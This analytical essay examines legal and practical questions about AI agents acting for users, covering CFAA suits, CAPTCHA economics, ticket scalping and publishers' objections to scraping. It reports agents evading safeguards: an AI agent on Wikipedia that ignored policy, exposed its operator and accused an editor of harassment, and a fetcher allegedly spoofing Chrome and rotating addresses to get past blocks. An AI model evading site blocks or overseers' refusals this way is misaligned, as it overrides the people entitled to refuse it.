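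Perplexity asked the trial court to dismiss the amended suit. Eslinger (2026) reports in *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* that, at a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about what Perplexity's own employees did, might be viable. Such a claim would avoid the Ninth Circuit's objection, because an employee who enters Amazon's site for Perplexity isn't there as a customer.

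*Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported on 1 December that the judge had then removed parts of the suit but let Amazon proceed with its claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads. Amazon hasn't proved those claims. At this stage a judge decides only whether the alleged facts, if true, could support them. This ruling would fit the August opinion if Comet reached Amazon differently on a phone than on a laptop, but that is a guess.

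### Agents that run on a provider's servers

The Ninth Circuit's decision relied on Comet's requests coming from the user's own device, but OpenAI's cloud browser sends requests from OpenAI's computers. The court expressly left open whether a provider's control over an agent could, on other facts, amount to entering a site's servers. Ropes & Gray advises AI companies that they are less likely to face CFAA claims if their agents contact sites from the user's own device.

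Perplexity's earlier product, "Buy with Pro," would be even harder to defend as the customer's own access. When it ordered through accounts that Perplexity managed, neither the connection to Amazon nor the login was the customer's.

If a court did find that a cloud provider accessed a site, it would have to decide whether that access was authorized, and Power Ventures remains the Ninth Circuit's precedent on that question. The provider would probably need the site's permission as well as the customer's, at least after the site had told it to stay out. An agent booking Ana's table may still be safe, because the restaurant's booking page is open to everyone and the hiQ decision protects access to public pages. An agent that logs in to her Amazon account faces more legal risk.

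This gives AI companies a bad incentive, because a company that wanted only to avoid liability would build agents that sites find harder to recognise. Two agents could do the same task for the same customer, but only the one running in the cloud would put its provider at much risk under the CFAA, even though it is easier to recognise.

### Wu's test: whose errand is it?

Wu thinks the location of the computer is a poor test, partly because so many agents are moving to their providers' servers. He would ask whose task the agent is carrying out. A provider whose agent follows the customer's directions would presumptively have the customer's authorization, and a site that objected would have to show that the provider had used the access for its own purposes.

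Suppose Ana asks an agent to buy detergent through her Amazon account. If the provider uses her login only for that purchase, Wu would treat its access as hers, whether the agent runs on her laptop or in a data centre. If the provider also uses her login to copy prices for a shopping index it sells, the copying is outside her request, and the provider can't rely on her permission for it.

Like Pattison and colleagues, Wu draws on agency law. Oracle v. Rimini Street (2018) also supports his argument. Rimini, a support company, used automated tools to download Oracle's materials for customers who had licences to them, although Oracle's terms forbade the method. The Ninth Circuit held that Rimini did not violate California's computer-access statute, because it generally had permission to take the materials. Ana's detergent purchase is similar, because Amazon lets her buy the detergent and objects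 only to how she does so.

The test may even explain the outcome in Power Ventures. The court spoke of Power continuing "its campaign" on Facebook's computers, which suggests that Power was pursuing its own business as well as its users' wishes. Wu's rule could therefore leave Power liable while protecting a provider that only shops for its customers. Under the rule, a site's objection to an agent would not be enough to expose the agent's provider to a federal hacking claim. Wu thinks giving sites such a veto would be unworkable now that large platforms send out agents too, citing Amazon's own "Buy for Me" feature.

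Wu's test is hard for a site to apply because the site never sees the instruction. Wu replies that the site can examine the requests that reach its servers and find out the rest through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over evidence. Amazon can afford that, but a restaurant owner can't. The requests also won't show what data the provider keeps afterwards. Wu's test gives a sensible answer once the facts are known, but the party with the least information has to find them. Goldman expects a similar problem with the court's own approach, because judges will have to examine what each provider does for its users. He predicts inconsistent results and high legal costs. He also wonders how the ruling fits with Ticketmaster's 2007 win over RMG, which supplied ticket brokers with buying software.

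In discussing Comet's disguise, Wu argues that Amazon's technical block was only a term of service written in code, because it targeted the customer's choice of software while her password remained valid. The same argument could apply to a CAPTCHA shown to a customer who has already logged in, since it tests what is operating the page, not whether she may use the account. On this reasoning, an agent that got past the CAPTCHA would not be hacking. But the Supreme Court left this point open in Van Buren, and a court could reasonably decide that a barrier built to keep out programs is a gate that is down for them.

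Even if courts accepted all of this, Wu's presumption would protect providers only from liability for hacking, while Pattison and colleagues want a presumption against blocking the agent. Wu expects sites to keep detecting and blocking automated traffic, closing accounts and suing for breach of contract, and he argues that they don't need the CFAA because they can do these things.

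## Does a real person behind each agent prevent spam and mass sign-ups?

The Ninth Circuit left sites free to keep blocking agents, so it matters whether they have a good reason to. According to the purpose version of the delegated-human argument, they have no good reason to block an agent that commits none of the abuses the human check exists to stop. This is less reassuring for spam and mass sign-ups, because a human check both distinguishes people from programs and makes each request take somebody a little time. Showing that an agent acts for a real person helps only with the first.

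Xu and Li (2026) point out in *Proof-of-Agentness* that a script needs no human attention and can repeat a request with almost no effort. If a forum requires thirty seconds of human attention per message, someone posting one message will hardly mind, but posting ten thousand would take more than 83 hours.

### Time and money as limits

A person who has T seconds and needs t seconds for each check can make at most T/t requests. If she sends an agent that can pass the check, the number of requests is limited by her budget divided by the cost of each attempt, instead of by her time.

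Some invented figures illustrate the change. A person who spends one hour on checks that take 30 seconds each can make 120 posts. If she instead spends 5 dollars on an agent that costs 1 cent per attempt, she can make 500 posts if every attempt succeeds. If only one attempt in five succeeds, she gets 100 posts at 5 cents each, fewer than by hand.

So an agent doesn't always produce more posts. But a person working by hand needs another hour to double her output, and she has only 24 in a day. With an agent, she can double it for another 5 dollars and run several copies at once while she does something else. If the site waives the check for delegated agents, she also doesn't pay for failed attempts.

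### How long people take to pass

The 30 seconds in the example is realistic for a hard puzzle but much too long for a checkbox. Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, paid 1,400 people online to solve ten CAPTCHAs each. Some knew this was the task, while others thought they were testing account sign-up forms. The table gives the participants' solving times, and the last column shows how many CAPTCHAs a person could solve in an hour at that speed if they did nothing else.

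| Type of check | Seconds per check | Checks per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking a box (reCAPTCHA) | 3.1–4.9 | 734–1,161 |
| Typing distorted text | 9–15.3 | 235–400 |
| Picking images (reCAPTCHA) | 15–26 | 138–240 |
| Picking images (hCaptcha) | 18–32 | 112–200 |
| Sliding a puzzle piece | 28–30 | 120–128 |
| Game-like puzzles | 18–42 | 85–200 |

People generally took longer to solve a CAPTCHA when it interrupted another task, and older people took longer than younger ones. In a follow-up study, 174 of the 574 participants quit before the end, even though they were being paid. CAPTCHAs therefore also drive away people a site wants.

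Times were shorter on a real website. For *Dazed & Confused*, Searles, Prapty and Tsudik (2023) added Google's reCAPTCHA v2 to a service that students at the University of California, Irvine, used to create accounts and recover passwords. The students, who did not know about the study, took 3.53 seconds on average over 9,141 uses. They averaged 1.85 seconds for the checkbox alone and 10.3 seconds when Google also showed them pictures, although the researchers had to infer from the times who had seen pictures. These were mostly young, practised internet users on the easiest setting, so other people would probably be slower. Still, at three or four seconds per check, a determined person could pass about a thousand times an hour.

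### Buying a way past the check

Spammers have long been able to pay people to solve CAPTCHAs for them. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues studied services that sell both solving software and real-time solving by people in *Re: CAPTCHAs*. Anderson (2010) quotes the researchers' conclusion that a CAPTCHA should "more properly be regarded as an economic" impediment than a technological one. On this view, a site owner should compare the price of getting past the CAPTCHA with what a spammer stands to gain.

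AI models are now another way to buy CAPTCHA solutions. *COGNITION* (2025) estimates that a model could solve many common types for less than 10 cents per success, while six harder types would cost 10 to 100 times as much. Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues paid their participants about 8 dollars an hour, or nearly 7 cents for 30 seconds. At those prices, a model isn't much cheaper than hiring a person.

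A professional spammer can already pay to get past a CAPTCHA, so blocking all agents may inconvenience Ana more than him. But few ordinary people would look for a CAPTCHA-solving service. If their AI assistant can post or register for them as often as they like, many more people will be able to send requests in bulk.

A site can respond with harder puzzles. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) presents a set that people solved 98.8% of the time, in 31 seconds on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, on its highest reasoning setting, solved 5.9% on the first attempt, and running it on the test set cost about $3,122. Companies have since released much stronger models, so those figures may be out of date. If the puzzles still work, they block Ana's agent as effectively as a spammer's.

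### Spammers can authorize agents too

Spammers are real people. Suppose Ben sells phone cases and asks his agent to advertise them on 500 forums that let anyone join. The agent does so using accounts in his own name. Its posts are spam even though Ben is a real person who will confirm that he sent it.

A defender can correctly answer that Ben's agent fails the first step of the argument, because the forum owners wouldn't let Ben post these adverts by hand either. But the owners could find this out only by reading the adverts or noticing how many there were. Proof that a real person had sent the agent would look the same for Ben's advert as for Ana's restaurant review. Mass sign-ups raise the same problem. One person can authorize an agent to open 500 accounts, and the site may object only to the number of accounts.

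The argument has more trouble with cases where nobody does anything wrong. To use invented numbers, suppose a volunteer software project has 10,000 users, any of whom may report a bug. Writing a useful report takes an evening, so perhaps 20 people a month bother. If an agent will look for bugs and write the report on request, 2,000 people might send one. The project would have welcomed a report from any of them, so each agent passes the argument's first step. But the argument is applied to one principal at a time, so it doesn't account for the volunteers having to read all 2,000 reports.

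### TomWikiAssist and the volunteers at Wikipedia

In the first week of March 2026, the account TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia, mostly on AI safety and long-term forecasting, and created several articles. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, one of them was a competent summary that could pass a casual review but not an expert's. The volunteers who review new articles recognised AI writing and flagged it on 6 March. The account soon admitted it was an AI agent built with Anthropic's Claude and OpenClaw, software that lets a model act on its own. Wikipedia already prohibited people from using AI to generate articles from scratch, and an editor blocked the account.

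This agent had a real person behind it. Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia's AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026) reports that the agent's creator, the chief technology officer of a financial modelling company, had told it to contribute to articles it found interesting. The agent wrote of its subjects, "I chose them," in a blog post quoted in 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*. If both accounts are right, one short instruction produced several articles, and volunteers had to check each of them.

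Editors still had to deal with the agent after blocking it. When one asked what it was for, it replied at length and named its supposed operator, which may have broken Wikipedia's rule against revealing people's identities. Another editor posted a string of characters designed to make Claude stop. The string had worked once before, but this time the agent accused the editor of harassment. The editor then searched the public history of the agent's code and found that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts.

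TomWikiAssist is weak evidence that agents are flooding Wikipedia. The Wikipedian describes it as working at a human pace and causing more drama on its talk page than damage to the encyclopedia. At that pace, a 30-second check would barely have slowed it. A defender of delegated agents can also argue that their position doesn't cover this case, because a delegated agent must stay within its principal's own permissions and Wikipedia's rule applied to TomWikiAssist's creator too. The case is better evidence of how little effort a principal may spend on work that takes other people hours to deal with.

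Some Wikipedia editors expect more agents. On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, which ignored warnings and used residential proxies, connections that make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes. Ilyas Lebleu proposed a stricter rule on AI-written text that Wikipedia adopted that month. Lebleu told Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, that an agent can "run wild 24 hours per day", and thought it could cause far more disruption than a human editor, even one who used a language model.

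People can also overload reviewers without sending an agent. Wiki Education, which trains new Wikipedia editors, reports in *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* that it checked articles a detection tool had flagged as AI-written. In most of them, nearly every sentence with a citation failed verification. Its staff spent far more time cleaning up the articles than the editors had probably spent creating them.

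A human check would have admitted those editors, because they were human. Passing the check was always a small part of the work of submitting an encyclopedia article. The hours of reading and writing did much more to limit how many articles people submitted, and a language model removes most of those hours even if a person pastes in the text. Harder puzzles can't restore those hours, and Wikipedia has instead made articles easier to reject. Under a policy described in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles*, an administrator can quickly delete an AI-generated article that meets certain criteria.

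### Limits per person

Supporters of admitting agents can reply that sites have better ways to limit volume than wasting everyone's time. A site could give each person a fixed allowance of posts or accounts, whether she uses it herself or through an agent. As in Lane's proposal, the allowance could start low and rise for people with a good record. This would also spare honest visitors much tedium. In *Dazed & Confused*, Searles and colleagues estimated that people had spent 819 million hours on reCAPTCHA v2, though they extrapolated from an old figure for daily users.

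A per-person allowance works only if the site can count the people behind the agents. If it allows five posts per account and Ben opens 100 accounts, he gets 500 posts. If each account costs 10 cents to set up, he pays 2 cents per post. Reputation has the same weakness, because Ben can abandon an account with a bad record and start again. Cloudflare points out that a visitor blocked on today's web can open a new account with no loss of reputation.

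Some sites can already limit each person to one account. At Irvine, students had to log in to the university's network before they could reach the account service, so the university could have enforced that limit without a CAPTCHA. A forum that accepts anyone with an email address has no list of eligible people to check against. It can count network addresses, but people may share an address or use several. Cloud agents make this harder, since requests made on behalf of thousands of unrelated customers can come from the same provider's machines.

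Proof that someone authorized an agent doesn't necessarily help a site count the people behind its requests. Pattison and colleagues want agents to identify their principals, except for content that a person could view anonymously. For that content, they suggest that an agent could show that somebody has authorized it without revealing who. This would protect Ana's privacy. But if the proof includes nothing else, 500 requests from Ben look like one request each from 500 people. To limit requests per person, a site needs to know when two requests come from the same principal, even if it never learns the principal's name. Engineers are designing credentials that could enforce such limits.

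### Charging the agent instead

A site that can't count people could instead require computing work for each request. In *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam*, Dwork, Goldberg and Naor describe a scheme in which anyone who emails a stranger must attach proof that their computer did a small amount of work for that particular message. If the work takes 10 seconds, one computer can send at most 8,640 messages a day, and a spammer would need about 116 computers running all day to send a million. Someone who emails three strangers would barely notice the delay. The scheme doesn't depend on whether the sender is human, so Ana's agent could use it without pretending to be human.

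Xu and Li propose a test that adds a small cost to each request an agent makes. Before the site accepts the request, the visitor must read a passage and answer a question about it, which is easy for a language model but hard for a simple script. Eight models answered 96.5% of the questions correctly, using an average of 1,647 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). That would cost about 0.8 cents at an illustrative price of 5 dollars per million tokens. The test is meant to keep out simple scripts that pose as agents, and it would do little to stop Ben if each advert earns him more than a cent.

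Requiring money or computing also affects people differently from requiring time. Everyone has the same 24 hours in a day, but a company can afford far more computing than a student can. A requirement high enough to deter a well-funded spammer may keep out people with little money, including some the site most wants to hear from.

### When a site may still refuse

Pattison and colleagues accept that hundreds of agents like TomWikiAssist could overwhelm Wikipedia's volunteers, and they consider the block compatible with their principles. They would let a site restrict agents to prevent a concrete harm if no gentler measure would work. They also accept evidence from safety tests that shows how the harm could happen, so the site need not wait until it does.

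A per-person limit is clearly less restrictive than a ban. So under their test, a site that can count the people behind agents would have trouble justifying a ban on all agents as a defence against spam. A small forum that can't count them has a much better case for a ban, at least until it has a workable way to do so. The strength of an agent's claim to enter may therefore depend on the site, even when the person and the errand are the same.

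Even a perfect count of reports per person wouldn't help the software project with 2,000 sincere bug reports, because each person sent only one. The project would have to cap the total, pay for more reviewers or find a quick way to rank the reports. Ana's restaurant has an easier problem because its tables already limit bookings and it can allow one booking per phone number, although a fast agent may still get the last table before a person can.

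## Does a real buyer behind each agent prevent scalping?

A fast agent matters even more when a stadium's tickets sell out within minutes. Ticket sellers worry about two wrongs. One is evading a purchase limit, which lets a reseller collect hundreds of tickets meant for hundreds of fans. The other is buying faster than a person can when the seller meant everyone to compete at human speed. If Ana's agent buys one ticket and she goes to the concert, she has kept to the limit and nobody has scalped anything. But her agent may have beaten thousands of people who were clicking as fast as they could.

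### 10,000 tickets and 40,000 buyers

As an invented example, suppose a site has 10,000 tickets and 40,000 people want one each. If they all buy by hand and luck decides who gets through first, each has a 25% chance. Now suppose 4,000 of them use agents that are always faster than a person. All 4,000 get tickets. The other 36,000 compete for the remaining 6,000, so their chance falls to about 17%.

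If the 4,000 had bought by hand, they could have expected about 1,000 tickets between them. With agents they get 4,000, so about 3,000 tickets go to people with agents instead of people without them. Volume limits, which help against spam, don't prevent this because each agent places only one order.

The effect grows quickly as more people use agents. If A buyers use agents, and A is at most 10,000, everyone else's chance is (10,000 − A)/(40,000 − A). With 8,000 agents it is about 6%, and with 10,000 it is zero.

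### Unfair, or a better tool?

Someone defending the agents could reply that the race was never fair, because it favours people with fast connections and a free morning. A nurse on a day shift can't sit at a laptop at ten o'clock, and someone whose disability makes typing slow will rarely win. An agent gives both of them a better chance.

This is a good reply for the nurse, but nothing ensures that people like her will get the agents. Early users may mostly be people who already pay for AI subscriptions, many of whom could have done the clicking themselves. The advantage is also much larger than that of a fast connection, since in the example it turns a 25% chance into a certainty. And other buyers lose out when an agent succeeds, which isn't true of most errands. If Ana's agent fills in her tax return in a minute, nobody else has to wait longer.

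Whether Ana treats the other buyers unfairly depends largely on what the seller told them. If the seller announced only "first come, first served", she has broken no rule that the others were following. If the seller also prohibited automated buying, that rule probably kept many of the other 36,000 from using agents, and Ana's agent gains an advantage because they complied. They then have a complaint of their own, even if the seller doesn't mind selling to her.

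Sellers can write a separate rule for each of these worries. Ticketmaster's 2007 terms, quoted in *Ticketmaster L.L.C. v. RMG Technologies, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2007), allowed only personal use, limited the number of tickets per transaction, banned automated devices and forbade visitors to request a ticketing page more than once every three seconds. Ana's agent could obey all of these except the ban on automation. The three-second rule would slow a program that constantly reloads the page, but not one that clicks once the instant the sale opens.

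If all 40,000 buyers have equally fast agents, everyone's chance goes back to 25%. The agents save them a morning of clicking, but if each buyer pays 2 dollars for the service, together they spend 80,000 dollars and there are still only 10,000 tickets. If some agents are faster than others, the customers of the fastest provider get the tickets.

### Lotteries and auctions

A lottery would remove the race. The site could accept entries for two days and then draw 10,000 winners at random. Ana's agent could enter for her at any hour, and she would have the same chance as someone who entered by hand. The seller would no longer need a human check to protect slower buyers.

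A lottery would still attract people who enter casually because an agent makes it so easy. If 20,000 more people enter, everyone's chance falls to 10,000/60,000, or 17%, the same as for people without agents in the race. The seller could discourage this by charging winners automatically, so that only people willing to pay for a ticket would enter.

A lottery also rewards anyone who can enter more than once. If Ben adds 1,000 entries under false names to the original 40,000, he can expect about 244 tickets. He only needs to register the accounts in time. So a seller that switches to a lottery no longer has to worry about speed, but it has to check more strictly that each person enters only once.

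In *Ticketmaster Wins Big Injunction in Hannah Montana Case*, Goldman points out that first buyers can get a windfall when tickets cost less than people would pay, which encourages them to game a first-come, first-served sale. He asks why promoters don't use auctions or some other form of dynamic pricing. An auction would remove the race and much of the reseller's profit, but it would also give the tickets to whoever could pay most. A band that wants teenagers in the front row may prefer a lottery.

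### What the BOTS Act forbids

The U.S. *Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016* (the BOTS Act) makes it illegal for "any person" to circumvent a technological control that a ticket issuer uses to enforce its published "ticket purchasing limits" or to protect its "online ticket purchasing order rules". The Act does not define the second phrase, but it most naturally means rules about who gets to buy when, such as a queue. The Act also forbids people to sell tickets obtained this way if they took part in the circumvention, could have controlled it, or should have known about it. It applies to public events at venues that hold more than 200 people, so it does not cover Ana's restaurant booking.

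The Act has exceptions for investigating or enforcing the law and for computer security research, but those are the only two, and neither covers a person who buys a single ticket for her own use. So if a site protects its posted queue rules with a CAPTCHA, an agent that gets past it could put Ana in breach, even though she never meant to resell.

Ana could argue that solving a puzzle is different from getting around it. Congress didn't define "circumvent" either, so a court might agree. If the agent stopped and Ana completed the check herself, it would be hard to say that anyone had circumvented it. The Act also requires that the site posted the rule that the check protects. The Act's stated aim of "equitable consumer access to tickets" gives her only limited support, because the people her agent overtook are also consumers who want access.

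A bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) would separately ban using an application that performs automated tasks to buy tickets in ways that circumvent posted purchasing-order rules. Under that wording, Ana would have difficulty arguing that Congress was thinking only about purchase limits.

The practical risk to someone buying one ticket seems small. Only public authorities can sue under the Act, mainly the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general. According to AJC's *Georgia firm faces FTC fine for reselling tickets to Megan Moroney, Metallica* (2026), the FTC had enforced it only once before President Trump issued an executive order on ticketing in March 2025. Its cases since then have been against companies that buy or sell tickets in enormous numbers.

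### Key Investment Group's "no bots" defence

On 18 August 2025 the FTC sued Key Investment Group, a ticket broker in Maryland. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC* (2026), the company and its affiliates allegedly obtained more than 13,000 Ticketmaster accounts and bought more than 107,265 tickets between November 2022 and December 2023. They allegedly used thousands of invented names and credit card numbers, hundreds of SIM cards, and services that disguised their network addresses.

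Key Investment Group's main defence was that it didn't use bots. Its *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) argued that Congress had always meant the Act for people who use bots. According to Pollstar, the company's position was that human users bought the tickets with the help of digital tools. The company also said that Ticketmaster knew about these tools and didn't really enforce its limits.

The FTC's guidance gave this defence a little support. On one page, the FTC explains that the Act outlaws "computer software like bots" (FTC), while on another it says buying under fake identities is also illegal (FTC).

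In April 2026 Judge George Russell refused to dismiss the case. He noted that the word "bots" does not appear in the Act's operative text, which applies to "any person". He reasoned that the same harm could come from bots, the people who program them, or "individuals who work in concert to recreate what bots otherwise accomplish". Two senators, one of whom had drafted the Act, told the court that the root problem was scalpers who broke the rules. Russell also held that the Act applies regardless of how vigorously a ticket issuer enforces its policies, and he postponed deciding whether Ticketmaster had condoned the buying.

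Under the ruling, the test is evasion, whether or not software does it. The ruling comes from a single trial judge who had to assume that the FTC's allegations were true, and nobody has proved them yet. The FTC's *Semiannual Federal Court Litigation Status Report* (2026) shows that the company filed its answer in May, and that by the end of June the two sides were disputing whether the court should strike out six of the company's defences.

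The company had also sued the FTC first, in July 2025. In its complaint, Key Investment Group (2025) objected that the agency's reading would catch an unknown number of people who use more than one account. That worry is reasonable for a couple who each hold a Ticketmaster account and try both, but it is less persuasive from a company accused of having thousands of accounts. Koenig (2026), in *FTC Must Face Ticketers' Challenge To Its BOTS Act Case*, reports that the judge let this constitutional challenge continue as well.

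### Ticketmaster and the other brokers

The FTC's second case of 2025, filed with seven states in September, was against Ticketmaster and its parent, Live Nation. According to CelebrityAccess' *Ticketmaster Seeks Dismissal Of FTC Ticketing Case* (2026), the agency and the states allege that Ticketmaster ignored brokers who broke its limits and collected as much as $3.7 billion in resale fees between 2019 and 2024. Ticketmaster replied that the Act reaches only resellers who use bots, not the platforms that host them.

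On 28 September 2026, a judge in California let the FTC's ticket scalping claims against Live Nation go ahead (Atkins, 2026, *Live Nation Can't Ditch FTC's Ticket Scalping Case*). In October, Live Nation complained that the FTC was pursuing it for failing to block all abuse perfectly (Eslinger, 2026, *Live Nation Says FTC Twists BOTS Act To Target Ticketmaster*). The FTC answered in November that Live Nation couldn't escape the suit by blaming unnamed scalpers and bot operators (Bolado, 2026, *FTC Says Live Nation Can't Duck Suit By Blaming Scalpers*). If the allegations are true, a company can run human checks on its site and still earn money from people who get around its limits.

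Two later suits concern brokers who relied heavily on human workers. The FTC alleged that Elite Events, a Georgia company that also traded as Smart Scalpers, employed hundreds of buyers, many of them abroad. Elite settled in July 2026 without admitting or denying the allegations. It will pay $300,000 of a penalty of more than $10.7 million because it couldn't afford the rest. ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues ticket broker for allegedly violating purchase limits* describes a much larger case against REPS & Company. The FTC says that the company bought more than 18.5 million tickets and that its workers, most of them in the Philippines, ran thousands of accounts.

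The table shows the FTC's allegations about four concerts. The last column divides the tickets by the accounts.

| Broker and concert | Accounts | Tickets | Tickets per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key Investment Group, Taylor Swift | 49 | 273 | 5.6 |
| Key Investment Group, Bruce Springsteen | 277 | 1,530 | 5.5 |
| Elite Events, Metallica | 75 | 277 | 3.7 |
| REPS, Beyoncé | about 1,300 | 7,624 | 5.9 |

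The limit was six tickets each for Taylor Swift and Metallica, so the average account in those two cases stayed within it. Taken alone, each purchase could have been a fan buying for friends. The seller could detect the evasion only by working out that one company controlled all the accounts.

A CAPTCHA wouldn't have stopped these workers, which supports the purpose version of the delegated-human argument. If a seller blocks Ana's agent while hundreds of hired buyers solve its puzzles by hand, it inconveniences a fan and still has much of its scalping problem.

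### Paying real people to be the buyers

The cases also suggest a way to scalp tickets with delegated agents. Besides inventing customers, Key Investment Group allegedly bought hundreds of Ticketmaster accounts from unrelated individuals, and used credit cards in the names of employees, friends and relatives. A broker could recruit principals in the same way. Suppose Ben pays 500 people to have their own agents buy four tickets each and pass the tickets on to him. He gets 2,000 tickets, even though every agent has a real principal who authorized the purchase and no account has exceeded the ticket limit.

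Proof that a real person sent the agent doesn't prevent scalping, because the seller needs to know who will use the ticket. The seller could print the buyer's name on each ticket and check it at the door, which would work equally well whether a person or a program had bought it. But a fan who fell ill couldn't easily give her ticket to a friend.

### Ticketmaster v. RMG

Long before AI agents, RMG Technologies sold ticket brokers a program for buying from Ticketmaster, and argued in court that the program was only a browser and that its customers did the buying. One customer, Chris Kovach, placed over 9,500 orders for 24,000 tickets over several years. Another made more than 600,000 requests in a day, about seven a second. Kovach testified that he could run over a hundred automated "workers" at once, each searching for tickets that met his instructions.

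RMG compared its program to Internet Explorer and said it wasn't an "automated device" because it needed a person to operate it. Its president added that every computer program is automated to some degree. The court called this claim specious, relying on an expert who explained that a person might have to set the program up, but it then generated requests by itself. Ana's agent would probably count as automated under this test too, even if it made only one purchase.

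In October 2007 the court granted Ticketmaster a preliminary injunction against RMG, although RMG's customers had bought the tickets. It found that RMG had probably infringed Ticketmaster's copyright by copying its web pages while building the software, and had probably encouraged its customers to infringe it too. RMG had also probably broken the site's terms and a law against supplying tools that get around controls on copyrighted material, which the court took to include the CAPTCHA. Ticketmaster's claim under the CFAA, the anti-hacking law at issue in Amazon's case, could not support the injunction because the company hadn't shown $5,000 of harm.

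RMG argued that Ticketmaster lost nothing, since it received full price for every ticket. The court answered that Ticketmaster was losing the public's goodwill. One fan had complained that within 20 seconds of a sale opening, there were no seats together at any price, while scalpers' sites had plenty. Fast agents that each bought one ticket for a real fan would leave fewer tickets on the scalpers' sites, but someone without an agent could still find nothing after 20 seconds.

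In his comments on McCarthy's post, Goldman asks how the RMG case fits with the Ninth Circuit's decision to treat the customer as the one accessing Amazon. Perhaps Ticketmaster should have been able to sue only RMG's customers, or perhaps Amazon should beat Perplexity under some other law. He finds the facts of RMG unclear, but has always understood that the company supplied its software to the brokers and kept helping them, for example by relaying their requests through its own network addresses.

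The two decisions can both be right because they answer different questions. The Ninth Circuit asked who had entered Amazon's computers. Copyright law can also hold a company responsible for encouraging or equipping someone else, so RMG could be liable even if only its customers were buying tickets. The court in RMG's case made this point about the claim that RMG had contributed to its customers' infringement.

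A company whose agent passes a CAPTCHA isn't necessarily in RMG's position. The law on supplying tools targets products that are designed or marketed mainly to get around a control, or that have little other commercial use. RMG advertised "stealth technology" that would keep Ticketmaster from ever blocking its customers. A general-purpose agent that also books restaurants and fills in forms is very different, particularly if it leaves CAPTCHAs to the user. A company that sold an agent specifically to beat the ticket queue would be much closer to RMG, even if each customer bought one ticket and went to the concert.

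## Does acting for one reader answer a site's objection to scraping?

If Ana's agent reads a dishwasher review, everyone else can still read it, whereas concert tickets run out. Publishers object to automated reading because it loads their servers, earns them no advertising money and may give an AI company material to reuse. An agent acting for one reader can avoid the reuse if its provider keeps nothing for itself, but it still loads the server, and the adverts may go unseen.

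### Training, search and users' questions

In its review of the year's internet traffic, Cloudflare (2025) sorts most AI crawling by purpose. Training crawlers collect pages in bulk to train models. Search crawlers index pages so that an AI service can find them later. "User action" covers visits a bot makes because somebody has asked a chatbot a question. Cloudflare puts bots whose purpose it can't determine in a separate group.

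Automated fetching is closest to ordinary reading when an agent opens a page to answer one person's question. Training and search crawlers copy pages that nobody is waiting for, although a search index can send readers to the site. When Ana asks which dishwasher is quietest, her agent opens pages she could have opened herself, when she wants the answer. The main difference is that she may never see them.

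The boundaries are not always this clear. Google's crawler, Googlebot, collects pages for both search and training. OpenAI runs a separate bot for each purpose, but if a site allows both bots, the company may use a single crawl for both to avoid fetching the same pages twice.

### Cloudflare's test and Perplexity's reply

On 4 August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its crawlers to get into sites that had refused them. Some Cloudflare customers had blocked both of Perplexity's declared bots: PerplexityBot, which builds its index, and Perplexity-User, which fetches pages for users. These customers complained that Perplexity could still get their content.

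Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025) describes a test on newly bought domains that no search engine had indexed. Cloudflare's staff used a robots.txt file to tell all automated visitors to stay out, and set up firewall rules against Perplexity's declared bots. When they asked Perplexity about the sites, it gave them detailed answers about the content.

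According to Cloudflare, after the firewall blocked the declared bot, another visitor requested the pages while claiming to be Chrome on a Mac. This visitor switched between network addresses outside Perplexity's published range. Cloudflare says it saw the same behaviour across tens of thousands of domains. It counted 3 to 6 million disguised requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million under Perplexity's declared name. It also says the disguised visitor failed its human checks.

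Perplexity's *Agents or Bots?* (2025) disputes both the numbers and the word "crawling". According to Perplexity, a crawler visits millions of pages to build a database, whether or not anyone wants them, whereas its own agent fetches a page only when a user's question requires it. Perplexity says the agent uses the content immediately and that the company neither stores it nor trains on it. It points out that Google's "user-triggered fetchers" also put the user's request ahead of robots.txt.

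Perplexity said Cloudflare had mistaken other companies' traffic for Perplexity's. It said the 3 to 6 million requests came from BrowserBase, a service that runs browsers in the cloud, and that Perplexity sent fewer than 45,000 requests a day through it. If so, Cloudflare overstated the disguised traffic more than 60-fold.

Even so, Perplexity's reply doesn't explain how it had detailed knowledge of the sites Cloudflare had just created for its test. Mistaking somebody else's traffic for Perplexity's could inflate a daily total, but it couldn't give Perplexity that knowledge. Perplexity said it occasionally used BrowserBase for "highly specialized tasks". One of those tasks may have been reading a site that had blocked Perplexity's own bots, though this is a guess.

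The test is also weak evidence of bulk collection, because each fetch followed a question somebody had asked Perplexity about the site. It shows Perplexity making the kind of fetch it defends, on a site that had refused it. Cloudflare's customers had blocked Perplexity-User as well as PerplexityBot, so they had already considered visits on behalf of users and refused those too. Perplexity's claim that a person wanted the page is compatible with Cloudflare's claim that the site had turned its bot away.

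Both companies had a commercial interest in the dispute. Cloudflare had launched new controls over AI crawlers about a month earlier, and Perplexity's product depends on reaching pages. But Cloudflare also ran the same test on ChatGPT. OpenAI's fetcher, ChatGPT-User, read the instruction in the robots.txt file and stopped. When Cloudflare's staff removed the instruction and showed it a block page instead, it stopped again.

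### What robots.txt means when a user asks

OpenAI no longer promises that ChatGPT-User will comply with robots.txt. PPC Land reports that the company removed wording to that effect from its documentation on 9 December 2025. OpenAI now says that because a user initiates these visits, the rules "may not apply".

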